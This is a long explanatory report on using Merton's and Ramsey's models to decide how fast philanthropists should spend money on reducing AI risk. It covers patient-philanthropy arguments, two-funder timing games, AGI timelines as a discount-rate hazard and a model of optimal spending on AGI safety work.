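# Merton's portfolio problem and the timing of philanthropic spending on AI risk

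## Merton's model and how a donor can use it

Merton's portfolio problem in finance is to decide how fast to spend a fortune and how to invest the rest. The economist Robert Merton posed and solved it in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (1969), with a private investor in mind. A donor with a fortune faces the same kind of choice. Each year the donor decides how much to give away and how to invest the rest, and a dollar given this year can't also earn a return and pay for something later.

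Donors who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI disagree sharply about when to spend their money. Some would invest for decades before giving, others would spend most of it within a few years, and a newer group would wait until AI systems can do the work it would pay for. Much of the argument starts from Merton's model, or from a simpler one without risky assets that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Philip Trammell, who worked on the question at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, introduced Ramsey's model to the debate about philanthropy.

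### The problem

Write W for the donor's wealth and x for the yearly amount the donor gives away. The donor puts a share π of the fund into stocks and the remainder into a safe asset. The safe asset earns r a year after inflation. Stocks earn μ on average, with volatility σ (the standard deviation of their yearly return). Over a short time dt, wealth then changes by

dW = [(r + π(μ − r))W − x] dt + πσW dB

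The square bracket holds the expected change, which is investment income minus grants. In the last term, dB is a random shock, independent from one moment to the next, that moves the fund more when the donor holds more stocks.

The donor wants to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) u(x(t)) dt, with u(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η)

Here u(x) is the good that spending at rate x does. When η = 1, the formula for u is undefined, and the logarithm of x is used instead. The sum covers an infinite time horizon, which suits a foundation better than a person.

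Two numbers in Merton's model describe the donor's situation, and most of the later disagreement is about them. One is the discount rate δ, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it comes. At δ = 2%, a benefit ten years away counts for about 82% of the same benefit today. One possible reason to discount is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible". But a donor without that preference may still discount for practical reasons, such as the chance that the money becomes useless. If that chance is a constant 1% a year, it adds exactly one percentage point to δ, because the probability that the money is still useful at time t falls by 1% a year.

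The curvature η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. If the donor doubles yearly giving, the last dollar does half as much good as before when η = 1, a quarter as much when η = 2, and about 71% as much when η = 0.5. η also determines how much the donor dislikes risk, because someone whose best opportunities run out quickly gains little from a windfall and loses a lot in a crash.

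### The solution

Let V(W) be the most good, in expectation, that a donor with wealth W can still do. Because the horizon is infinite, V depends on how much money is left and not on the date. At the best plan it satisfies what mathematicians call the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

δV = max over x and π of { u(x) + V′·[(r + π(μ − r))W − x] + ½V″π²σ²W² }

The terms in braces are the good done by grants now, the value of the fund's expected growth, and the effect of volatility, which is negative because V″ is negative. The best x satisfies x^(−η) = V′, meaning the last dollar granted does as much good as the last dollar kept. The best π is −V′(μ − r)/(V″Wσ²).

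It remains to find V. A donor with twice the money faces the same problem at twice the scale, so it is natural to try V = A·W^(1−η)/(1−η) for some constant A. Put that into the equation and every power of W cancels. Solving for A yields both of Merton's results:

π = (μ − r)/(ησ²)

x/W = [δ − (1 − η)(r + (μ − r)²/(2ησ²))]/η

The formulas have not changed since 1969. The hard part was proving that no other plan does better, and for decades the published proofs had gaps or needed extra restrictions. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2020), in *An elementary approach to the Merton problem*, gave a short proof that holds whenever the formula for x/W is positive. *High risk aversion Merton's problem without transversality conditions* (2025) returns to the case where η is above 1.

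Both formulas give constants, so a donor who follows them keeps the same share in stocks at every level of wealth and gives away the same fraction each year. If the fund halves, so do the grants. The stock share rises with the extra return on stocks and falls with their variance and with η. It doesn't depend on δ, so a patient donor and an impatient one with the same η should hold the same portfolio.

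### The version without stocks

Most writing on patient giving uses Trammell's formulation of the Ramsey rule and leaves out stocks. Merton's model adds risky assets. Setting μ = r in Merton's rule gives the Ramsey rule, but deriving the Ramsey rule directly shows more clearly why it holds.

Suppose the donor moves a dollar of giving from today to a date t years ahead. It grows to e^(rt) dollars, and the donor marks down the good it does by e^(−δt). On the best plan such a move can neither help nor hurt, so x(0)^(−η) = e^((r−δ)t)·x(t)^(−η). Spending must therefore grow at the rate (r − δ)/η. The donor's grants, discounted at the rate of return, must also add up to the starting fund, and this fixes the first year's spending:

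x/W = r − (r − δ)/η = (δ − (1 − η)r)/η

The spending rate is the return minus the growth rate the donor wants for future grants. With a $100 million fund, a 2% return, δ = 0.5% and η = 2, grants should grow by 0.75% a year. That leaves 1.25% of the fund, or $1.25 million, to spend in the first year. Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest, bases *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020) on this schedule and credits Trammell for its form.

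Merton's fuller rule is the same rule with r replaced by r + (μ − r)²/(2ησ²). The new expression is the certainty-equivalent return, the certain return that the donor would accept in exchange for the best mixed portfolio. So arguments based on the Ramsey rule mostly apply to a fund that holds stocks too, provided "return" means this risk-adjusted figure and not the average return of the stock market.

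### A worked example

Let the safe return be 2%, the expected stock return 7% and volatility 18%, all after inflation. Merton's formulas then give:

| Curvature η | Share in stocks | Spending rate at δ = 0.5% | at δ = 2% | at δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 154% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 309% | no solution | no solution | 10.3% |

A share above 100% means borrowing to buy stocks, which Merton allowed without limit.

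At η = 2 the portfolio has an expected return of about 5.9%. A donor with δ = 0.5% spends 2.2% of the fund a year and can expect it to grow by about 3.6% a year. With δ = 10% the donor spends 7% a year and the fund shrinks, on average, by about 1% a year. Even 7% is slow spending for someone who expects only a few decisive years. The rate stays this low because, with curvature of η = 2, each extra percentage point of discount rate adds only half a point to the spending rate.

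These rates are lower than what most endowments pay out. Elm Wealth's *Spending Like You'll Live Forever* (2021), a wealth manager's essay on endowments, applied Merton's rule to a fund with a safe return of zero, a 6% expected return on risky assets, 16% volatility and a 2% discount rate. The best spending rate was 2.4%. American college endowments spent 4.2% on average, which was also the rate that would hold this fund's typical value steady. A fund spending 4.2% for a century would need about a third more money at the start to do as well as one spending 2.4%. Spending 4.2% would be best if the trustees had a discount rate of 7%, while a discount rate of zero would lower the best rate to 1.6%. These results depend on the low safe return, but an outsider can use the same method to infer the discount rate implicit in a foundation's spending.

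Elm Wealth also suggests estimating δ by asking the trustees what fraction of the fund they would spend each year if its only investment were a safe asset that returned nothing after inflation. Under the Ramsey rule with r = 0, their answer equals δ/η, so multiplying it by η gives δ.

(Inflation needs some care here. Herdegen and colleagues show that a switch of accounting units, say from real to nominal dollars, changes the δ that describes a given donor unless η = 1, while the best spending rate stays the same. A discount rate taken from one source and a return taken from another may not belong together.)

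### Why better returns can mean giving more now

Whether a donor who finds a better investment should give less today and wait depends on η. Merton explained why by splitting the response to a higher return into two effects. A higher return makes the donor richer over the whole future, which is a reason to spend more at every date, including now. This income effect raises the spending rate by one point for each extra point of return. A higher return also means that each dollar held back buys more later, and this substitution effect lowers the spending rate by 1/η points.

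For each extra percentage point of return, the donor therefore raises spending by half a point at η = 2 and cuts it by a full point at η = 0.5. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and the spending rate is δ whatever the return. Access to stocks has the same effect as a higher return. In the example with δ = 0.5% and η = 2, it raises spending from 1.25% to 2.2%.

If good grant opportunities run out quickly (η above 1), a much richer fund in thirty years would have trouble finding enough grants worth making, so the donor does better to spend more now. If they run out slowly, the later fund can put nearly all of its extra money to good use.

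### When waiting always wins

The table has two empty cells. With η = 0.5 and these returns, no best plan exists unless δ exceeds about 4.9%.

The riskless case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the donor gives nothing until some date T and then spends the whole fund in a burst. The fund has grown by e^(rT), so the good done grows by e^((1−η)rT), and discounting multiplies it by e^(−δT). If δ is less than (1 − η)r, the product keeps rising with T. Whatever date the donor picks, a later one is better, and yet a donor who always waits does no good at all. With stocks the same reasoning applies to the certainty-equivalent return, which at η = 0.5 is 9.7%; half of that is the 4.9% threshold. (Merton assumed a stricter condition, which would require about 6.8% here. Herdegen and colleagues showed that the weaker one is enough.)

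One can also fix the discount rate δ and find how high risk aversion η must be for the model to give an answer. *The Merton Problem with a Drawdown Constraint on Consumption* (2012) states that an investor whose risk aversion is at or below a threshold can find plans with infinite expected utility. For the returns in the example, the threshold is about 0.73 when δ = 2% and about 0.92 when δ = 0.5%. A very patient donor thus gets an answer only if the value of extra spending falls almost as fast as it does under logarithmic utility, or faster. The model gives an answer at η = 1 for any positive discount rate, and at η = 2 even for δ = 0, where the optimal spending rate is about 2% a year.

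The infinite value comes from assuming that money compounds at the same rate forever, which no actual economy offers, so the missing solution shouldn't be read as advice to wait forever. For a donor with low η and low δ, the best spending schedule depends on when the compounding stops or something destroys the fund, and the basic model includes neither.

### Should patient donors invest differently?

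In Merton's formula, the discount rate doesn't affect the portfolio. But the formula assumes that returns in one year don't depend on returns in earlier years, and historically stocks have shown a weak tendency to fall back after several good years and recover after several bad ones. This tendency matters most in the distant years, which a patient donor cares more about. Dickens therefore tested whether donors with low discount rates should hold different assets.

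For this test, Dickens replaced the model's random returns with historical ones. For a given η and δ, Dickens searched for the combination of leverage (dollars of stock held per dollar in the fund) and spending rate that would have done the most good. The historical records are too short to represent the model's infinite horizon, so Dickens repeated each one until it covered centuries. Dickens also averaged over all possible starting dates so that a lucky or unlucky first decade would not skew the result.

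For US stocks from 1926 to 2021, with η = 2, raising the discount rate from 0% to 3% lowered the best leverage from 1.47 to 1.40 and raised the best spending rate from 5.56% to 6.89%. With η = 1, the best leverage was 2.16 at discount rates of both 1% and 3%, and the best spending rates were 1.00% and 3.02%, almost exactly what the theory predicts. British data from 1871 to 2015 showed the same pattern, with the best leverage falling only from 1.79 to 1.76 at η = 2.

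Two complications did not change the conclusion. The first is that nobody knows the true average return of stocks. This uncertainty matters more over long horizons, which gives careful, patient donors a reason to use less leverage. The second is that patient donors can tolerate having their money locked up for years. In a simulation with ten-year lockups, they put one to five percentage points more into private equity than impatient donors did. But Dickens read the evidence as showing that a leveraged portfolio of small, cheap public companies would have matched any premium private equity had earned.

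Dickens concluded that low-discount donors need not invest differently, because the gap in leverage is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the right leverage. That seems right, and it means that donors who disagree about patience are disagreeing about the spending rate. The estimated spending rates deserve less trust than the differences between them. By Merton's formula, a rate of 5.56% at δ = 0 and η = 2 implies a certainty-equivalent return of about 11%, against 3.9% in the worked example, and a donor who doubts that the next century will match the American record should not use that rate. Dickens also set aside the possibility that AI will soon transform markets, remarking that this would change how to invest but that it was unclear how.

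### Where a donor's position differs

Merton's investor faces the same investment opportunities forever. Merton (1971) relaxed this assumption for markets by allowing for changing price behaviour, wage income, uncertain lifespans and default on "safe" assets. For a donor, the larger problem is that grant opportunities change too. A dollar may do more good in ten years because people have learned what works, or less because somebody has already paid for the best projects. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* includes such changes in δ, but says they don't really belong there because they affect the cost of doing good rather than its value. Even as an approximation, this works only if the cost changes at a steady rate. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, let the cost of doing good, the interest rate and the discount rate all vary over time.

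The model also has only one funder, but diminishing returns depend on a cause's total funding from all donors. Suppose a field gets $100 million a year, of which one donor supplies $10 million. If that donor doubles the gift, the total rises by a tenth, and at η = 2 the value of the last dollar falls by about 17%. If the donor were the field's only funder, doubling the gift would reduce that value by 75%. A small donor should therefore care much less about smoothing their own grants than the formula suggests, and much more about when other donors will spend. Trammell (2021) found in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that when funders differ in patience, the less patient may do all the early giving and the more patient all the later giving.

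Merton's model also assumes that money stays useful. A constant yearly chance of losing everything can be included in δ, as above, but the yearly chance that advanced AI arrives may rise steeply and then fall. Its arrival may also leave money with some value, or make it more valuable. Grants to reduce AI risk are meant to lower the chance of catastrophe, which is one of the reasons for discounting, but the model treats δ as a fixed number that spending can't change.

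## The case for investing for decades before giving

Philip Trammell's central argument for investing first and giving much later is based on most people's impatience. Most people would rather have a benefit now than the same benefit in twenty years, and they care less about their descendants than about themselves, so anyone who wants to borrow their savings must pay them extra to wait. A donor who cares equally about people at every date can collect that extra payment without losing anything they value.

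### How a donor gains from other people's impatience

*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, an essay on "rates of pure time preference", gives the example of investors who earn 7% a year and discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. If a 7% return leaves them indifferent between spending and saving, the cost of making someone better off must be rising by only about 5% a year, because the other two percentage points compensate them for waiting. A donor with no pure time preference can therefore do about 2% more good by investing for a year and then giving. With compounding, the donor can do 2.7 times as much good after fifty years and 7.2 times as much after a century.

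Trammell made the case to a wider audience in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. One example was that a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as the freehold, so someone who buys the land and sells the lease pays only about 10% of the price for all use of the land after the first century.

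The argument doesn't depend on continued economic growth. If growth stopped, returns would probably fall, but people would also stop becoming harder to help, and the gap due to impatience would remain. Trammell also expects later donors to know more. Two hundred years ago nobody understood germs, so no donor could have known that bed nets against malaria were a good idea.

Trammell argues that a high risk of extinction need not defeat the case for investing first, because investors demand higher returns when they see such a risk. On his account, a widely recognised risk of 1% a year should raise the interest rate by about a percentage point and compensate the donor for waiting. But this works only for risks that investors recognise and price, so a donor who thinks markets underrate a danger gets no compensation for it.

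### The patient donor's discount rate

In 2020 Dickens put rough numbers on the practical reasons that even a patient donor has to discount:

| Reason to discount | Dickens's 2020 estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Superintelligent AI that makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift in an individual | 10% |
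| Changing opportunities | −10% to +10% |

Dickens arrived at 0.5% to 2.3% a year for an institution, leaving out changing opportunities. The AI estimate rests on forecasts from 2020 and earlier and is now mainly of historical interest. The expropriation estimate comes from stock-market history, since only Russia and China, out of 23 major countries, had seized investors' assets wholesale since 1900. A negative rate in the last row means that opportunities are improving. The range in that row is wide enough to outweigh all the others, and it may matter most for a young field.

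Trammell based the 0.5% for institutions on what Trammell called a cursory look at foundations and similar bodies of the past thousand years. Those that set out to last and had fairly well-defined values kept their money and purpose for about 200 years. A constant rate of 0.5% a year implies an average life of 200 years, though only 37% of such funds would reach that age.

Individuals' values drift much faster. Dickens's 10% rate comes from surveys of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. At that rate, someone who saves privately and plans to give at sixty loses far more to drift, on average, than they gain from other investors' impatience. Trammell's remedy is a donor-advised fund, an account that lets the donor choose the charity and the date later but not take the money back.

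Under logarithmic utility, these estimates are also the best spending rates. Trammell guessed in the interview that effective altruist donors were spending about 5% of their assets a year, which he thought was a little high.

### When another funder pays first

A cause usually has several funders, and this strengthens the case for waiting. Trammell modelled two funders of one public good, which both value no matter who pays for it. The good done at any moment depends on their total spending. Each funder has a fixed budget and a constant discount rate, and decides only when to spend.

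If the impatient funder is paying generously today, the present is already well funded and the later years are short of money, so the patient funder's money does more good later. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* describes this with a funding bar. The impatient funder has a lower bar, so while their money lasts they will pay for anything the patient funder would, and the patient funder's own grants would change nothing. The impatient funder can leave the later years to the patient funder, who is sure to cover them. Even a small difference in patience can therefore produce a sharp division of labour over time.

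Trammell examined several versions of the game. In one, the impatient funder cares only about their own grants and ignores everyone else's, as many real donors seem to. In the others, both funders care about their combined grants. If they commit to their schedules simultaneously, or the impatient one commits first, there is a single equilibrium, which leaves both worse off than a deal would. If they can keep adjusting to each other's past spending, there are many equilibria, some of them efficient.

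The impatient funder has the stronger bargaining position. By spending faster and running out sooner, they can make the patient funder take over earlier, because the patient funder won't leave the later years unfunded. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. A rich enough patient funder can counter it with subsidies, such as a promise to match whatever the impatient funder spends on the cause twenty years from now. Trammell found in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that the patient funder often does best to invest everything until they can afford such subsidies.

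### How long is the wait?

The version in which the impatient funder ignores the patient one is simple enough to solve by hand. The calculation below is original to this report, not quoted from Trammell.

Let the impatient funder have discount rate δi and starting budget Bi, and the patient funder δp and Bp. Utility is logarithmic, so the impatient funder pays out a share δi of their remaining fund Wi each year. The patient funder would like the two funds together to pay out only a share δp. While the impatient funder alone spends more than that, the patient funder adds nothing. They begin when

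δi·Wi = δp·(Wi + Wp)

which means when the patient fund is (δi − δp)/δp times the size of the other. Both funds earn the same return, but one of them is also paying out δi a year, so the ratio Wp/Wi grows at rate δi. It therefore reaches the required level after

t = (1/δi) ln[(δi − δp)Bi/(δp·Bp)]

years. The return on investment cancels out. With δi = 4% and δp = 0.5%, the patient fund must be seven times the size of the other. That takes about 49 years if the budgets start equal, and about 106 years if the patient funder starts with a tenth as much.

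Trammell has informally suggested a wait of "about fifty years" for two equal funders, one of them perfectly patient. This matches if "perfectly patient" means having no pure time preference, rather than δp = 0, which would make the wait infinite. The answer also changes little if both funders care about total spending and commit simultaneously. The equal-budget wait becomes 55 years, and the impatient funder starts by spending 4.5% of their fund instead of 4%, since they no longer need to save anything for later.

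The wait is much more sensitive to risks that threaten both funders. In the next table the two always differ by 3.5 points of impatience, while the risk they share (δp) rises:

| Shared yearly risk (δp) | Equal budgets | Patient funder has a tenth | Patient funder has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49 years | 106 years | 164 years |
| 2% | 10 years | 52 years | 94 years |
| 5% | none | 23 years | 50 years |
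| 10% | none | 9 years | 26 years |

For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, the other "funder" is more or less the whole world economy. Trammell guessed that the wait before giving would be on the order of a thousand years, and conceded that such a fund would probably not survive that long.

### How much does patience gain?

Trammell proved that the relative gain from acting patiently grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks. In the example, when the two budgets are equal, the patient funder's best plan adds about 8 times as much good as copying the impatient funder's schedule. It adds about 43 times as much when the patient funder has a tenth of the other's budget, and about 310 times as much when it has a hundredth. The gain is larger for a small fund because it can wait until the cause is very short of money and still be too small to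 use up the best opportunities when it starts to spend.

Nearly all of this gain comes from spending slowly rather than from spending nothing at first. A patient funder who ignored the other funder and paid out 0.5% of their own fund every year would still achieve 98% of the best result with equal budgets, and 94% with a tenth of the budget. So a donor can accept Trammell's reasoning and still make some grants now, which gives them a chance to learn. The gains are also very distant. For the funder with a tenth of the budget, half of the good that the best plan adds comes more than 440 years from now. If the model stops being accurate before then, most of the advantage disappears.

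On this view, legal minimum payouts appear to greatly reduce the good that patient funders can do. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year. Under that rule, the small patient funder in the example would add about a hundredth as much good as under the best plan. Donor-advised funds have had no such minimum, and Trammell took up the question as US senators were proposing one in 2021. Critics saw the nearly $150 billion in these funds as money withheld from charity. Another explanation, based on Trammell's model, is that patient donors are responding sensibly to other people's haste. That may be true of some accounts, but a donor who has not got round to giving would look the same from outside.

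The gains from planning are much smaller over a single lifetime. In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) calculated the best giving plan for a 25-year-old with $200,000 to give. Depending on the cause, that plan did 19% to 29% more good than spending at a constant rate. A better choice of investments raised impact by 29% to 101%. Irlam's donor has no impatient partner to wait for, and the money compounds only for decades. Irlam's figures therefore suit donors who don't expect a fund to outlive them better than Trammell's do.

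### Would the fund survive?

The history of long-term charitable funds includes many discouraging cases. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for two centuries. As Trammell recalled it, Philadelphia spent its share after about a hundred years and Boston put its share into low-return bonds. Islamic charitable trusts, called waqfs, came to own a large part of the economy in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, but they eventually lost most of that wealth to expropriation or war.

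Trammell has replied that such failures are not independent. If a region has a 0.5% chance each year of a conquest that wipes out all its waqfs, a new waqf there has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. A historian who counted a billion waqfs in that region and found no survivors would wrongly conclude that the chance was less than one in a billion. The point is sound, but it shows only that the record is compatible with a low hazard rate, not that the rate is low.

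Uncertainty about the yearly risk also favours waiting. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, a fund has a 42% chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk is certain to be the average of the two, the chance is 12%. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that this reasoning has limits because the futures in which everything goes well are also the ones in which patient donors have so much money that an extra dollar does less good.

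A harder problem is that the risk may grow with the fund. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* and the discussion below it, Bouchard (2025) guessed that governments would almost certainly outlaw the practice if foundations used it to amass great wealth. Trammell would spread the money over many separate funds, which protects against a raid on one conspicuous fund but not against a general law. Patient philanthropy already attracts public hostility. When the charity Founders Pledge set up a Patient Philanthropy Fund, Inside Philanthropy (2021) called it "jarring" to hear of a project that would spend "essentially nothing at all for a long, long time".

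Value drift is difficult to prevent because a fund can also change too little. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, has existed for about four centuries, and its money may now exceed the need. Trammell suggests that founders who are sure of their values write a charter that courts can enforce. Other founders must leave their successors some freedom and accept the risk of misuse.

### Would recipients rather have the money now?

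Bouchard's main argument starts with $10 billion for the world's poorest people. If they receive it today and invest it at 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century. If a foundation invests it for them at the same rate, they get the same sum but can't use any of it until then. If they would rather spend the money than invest it, spending presumably does them more good.

Trammell replies that future people also matter, and that today's recipients are impatient and care less about their descendants than an impartial donor would. A donor who wants what is best for all of them should therefore be more patient than the present generation would choose. This answers the objection only for donors willing to overrule living people on behalf of those not yet born, and Bouchard's appeal to the recipients' own preferences is an objection to overruling them.

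Bouchard also compares the cost of saving a life now and in a century. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million lives today. If poor countries are as rich in a century as the United States is now, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. As Bouchard says, this result is highly sensitive to its assumptions. A return of 7.5% would make the two options equal, while at 5% waiting would save only about 175,000 lives.

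The comparison also depends on the date chosen. Countries that are catching up may grow faster than the fund for a while, but once they have caught up, the cost of saving a life should grow roughly as fast as the world economy. If the world economy grows 2% a year, the fund in Bouchard's example overtakes giving now after about ten more years. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* makes the general point with a small model that assumes utility is logarithmic in consumption. In that model, a gift helps in proportion to its size relative to the recipients' income, so waiting does more good if the fund grows faster than that income.

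Trammell used an extreme case to show that catch-up growth can only delay this result. At a 4.4% return, a fund grows about 165,000-fold in 279 years, while people in rich countries become 250 times richer at 2% growth. On Trammell's figures, giving the fund to ordinary investors in rich countries at that point would do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. The example assumes that extra money still slightly improves the welfare of people that rich, and nobody has any evidence about that.

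### When a patient donor should spend now

Some donors think that ours is an unusually influential time and that waiting would waste it, but Trammell argues that this depends on how long the influential period lasts. If the next 400 years were all equally critical, a donor would still do better to invest and spend a far larger sum near the end. Spending now makes sense only if this year or decade offers much better opportunities than the rest of the fund's expected lifetime.

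*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* argues that some spending is itself a kind of investment. It therefore doesn't follow directly that people who put great weight on the far future, and who doubt that the present is special, should save their money, as some of them conclude. Trammell agrees that recruiting new donors can count as investment if it brings in more money than the market would and if the recruits are also willing to wait.

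Trammell makes an explicit exception for fleeting opportunities with an outsized long-term effect. A crisis doesn't qualify just by being severe. In March 2020 Trammell thought that COVID-19 probably didn't qualify, because most of the harm would fall within a few years and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay to reduce it. Advanced AI could qualify. Trammell said that if it is likely to arrive within about a decade, donors have an important and fleeting opportunity to spend and should take it. If it is further away, the answer is unclear, partly because AI might also raise returns or help institutions keep to their purpose. Trammell saw about a one in three chance of deciding within five years that the advice should have been to save less.

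The waiting-time model gives a rough estimate of how good a fleeting opportunity must be to be worth funding now. For the funder with a tenth of the budget and a 0.5% yearly risk, a dollar invested until the handover does about 41 times as much good as a dollar added to the impatient funder's grants today, so the opportunity would have to be about 41 times as good as those grants. The factor falls to about 6 with a 2% risk and about 1.4 with a 10% risk.

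## The case for spending quickly when advanced AI may be near

If a donor invests and waits, advanced AI may arrive before the money is spent and leave nothing useful to spend it on. If the chance of this is high enough, it outweighs both investment returns and the gain from other people's impatience. To include this risk in the discount rate, a donor needs to estimate how soon AGI will arrive and how likely money is to lose its use when it does.

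### AGI in the discount rate

Suppose AGI arrives at a constant hazard rate h. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht), so the median wait is (ln 2)/h. A median of 30 years corresponds to h of about 2.3% a year, a median of ten years to 6.9%, and a median of three years to 23%. If AGI makes money useless for the donor's purpose with probability q, the hazard rate of losing the use of the money is qh. The quick way to allow for this is to add qh to δ.

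For a donor with logarithmic utility, δ = 0.5% and a median AGI arrival time of three years, who is sure that money will be useless after AGI (q = 1), the best spending rate is 23.6% of the fund a year. With η = 2 and the stocks from the worked example, it is about 14%. Neither plan empties the fund before AGI arrives. Even without investment returns, a donor who spends 23.6% a year will on average still hold about half the money at that point, because the plan reserves some in case AGI comes late.

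For q below 1 the shortcut exaggerates the need for haste. It treats a fund that survives AGI's arrival as facing the same danger every year afterwards, but AGI arrives only once. The chance that money is still useful at time t is (1 − q) + q·e^(−ht), which never drops below 1 − q. Under logarithmic utility, the best spending rate until AGI arrives is then

x/W = 1/[(1 − q)/δ + q/(δ + h)]

For δ = 0.5%, this gives:

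| Median arrival | h | q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 7.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 23% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

The shortcut would put 12% in the bottom right cell instead of 1%. A very patient donor who thinks there is an even chance that money will stay useful for centuries will save nearly all of it for those centuries, however soon AGI comes. For such a donor, short timelines justify fast spending only if the donor is also nearly certain that money will be useless after AGI arrives.

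### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Leaders of AI companies now give very short timelines for AGI. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. If he means even odds by then, h is between 23% and 35% a year. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). As a constant hazard, that is about 95% a year. The highest figure for AI in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020) was 3%.

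Company leaders' AI forecasts have been fairly accurate, even though they have an interest in sounding confident. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while most other groups expected slower progress than occurred. Today, a median of three years until advanced AI seems a fair central input, and a median of ten years seems a cautious one.

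These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but money could stop being useful before or after AI gains those abilities. *Timelines to what?* argues for forecasting "when the most important decisions will get made" instead. If governments and companies make those decisions before AGI exists, a donor who wants to influence the decisions has less time than the AGI forecasts suggest.

q also depends on the donor's purpose. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, writes as a biologist who gives to global health. If superintelligence goes badly, ScienceMon won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need the help much. Either way q is close to 1. It is also close to 1, almost by definition, for a donor who pays for research to make the first AGI safe. A donor who wants to influence what happens after AGI should use a lower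 value.

### Less reason to wait for other funders

A shared hazard also weakens Trammell's case for letting impatient funders pay first. With q = 1, a median of 23 years adds 3 percentage points to both discount rates in the two-funder example, raising them from 4% and 0.5% to 7% and 3.5%. The patient funder's wait at equal budgets then falls from 49 years to zero. A patient funder with a tenth of the other's budget would still wait, but for 33 years instead of 106.

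With an added hazard of 20 percentage points a year, which gives a median of three and a half years, the smaller funder waits only about two years. The value of a dollar held back rises by only 3.5% a year, the gap between the two discount rates, so by the end of the wait it does about 8% more good than a dollar given at once. Without the added hazard, a dollar held until the end of the wait did 41 times as much good as one given at once.

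This calculation assumes that both funders react to the same forecast. If one donor expects AGI soon while everyone else spends as if it were far off, that donor has a discount rate of 20.5%, compared with 4% for the others. That makes the donor the impatient funder, who by Trammell's reasoning should spend first and leave later spending to the others.

### A model built for AI risk

A higher discount rate accounts for the deadline but not for the purpose of the grants, which is to make AGI's arrival go well. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model around that purpose in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is how much control the funder has, through personal contacts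 or policy, over how companies develop AGI.

With Cook and Corlouer's central values, the stocks of money M, research R and influence I change as follows:

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t)·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25I

Unspent money grows at r, but returns to spending within any one year diminish sharply. Doubling research spending yields only 23% more research that year, and doubling influence spending yields 15% more influence. Under the research equation, $100 million a year for ten years buys about five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year, before depreciation. A year without spending is therefore expensive to make up later.

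In the model, research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence fades at 25% a year, so half is gone in 2.8 years, because other companies overtake the ones the funder influenced. Existing influence makes more influence easier to gain, which the term I^0.3 represents, while competition makes it harder to gain, which c(t) represents. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

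The two stocks combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The exponent of 0.3 means that research can replace influence only in part. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness gains little when S is far below S₀, most around S₀, where the chance of success is one half, and little again beyond it. The constant l sets how steep the middle is. (Cook and Corlouer's technical description omits the reciprocal, which would give "probabilities" above 1 that fall as preparedness rises.)

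The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−δt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. Cook and Corlouer fitted a log-normal curve to two forecast dates, so the hazard first rises and later falls. Their δ of 2% covers other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless. AGI itself enters through p(t), and money left over when it arrives counts for nothing.

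The model can also include a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money on last-minute work. This option is not included in the main results.

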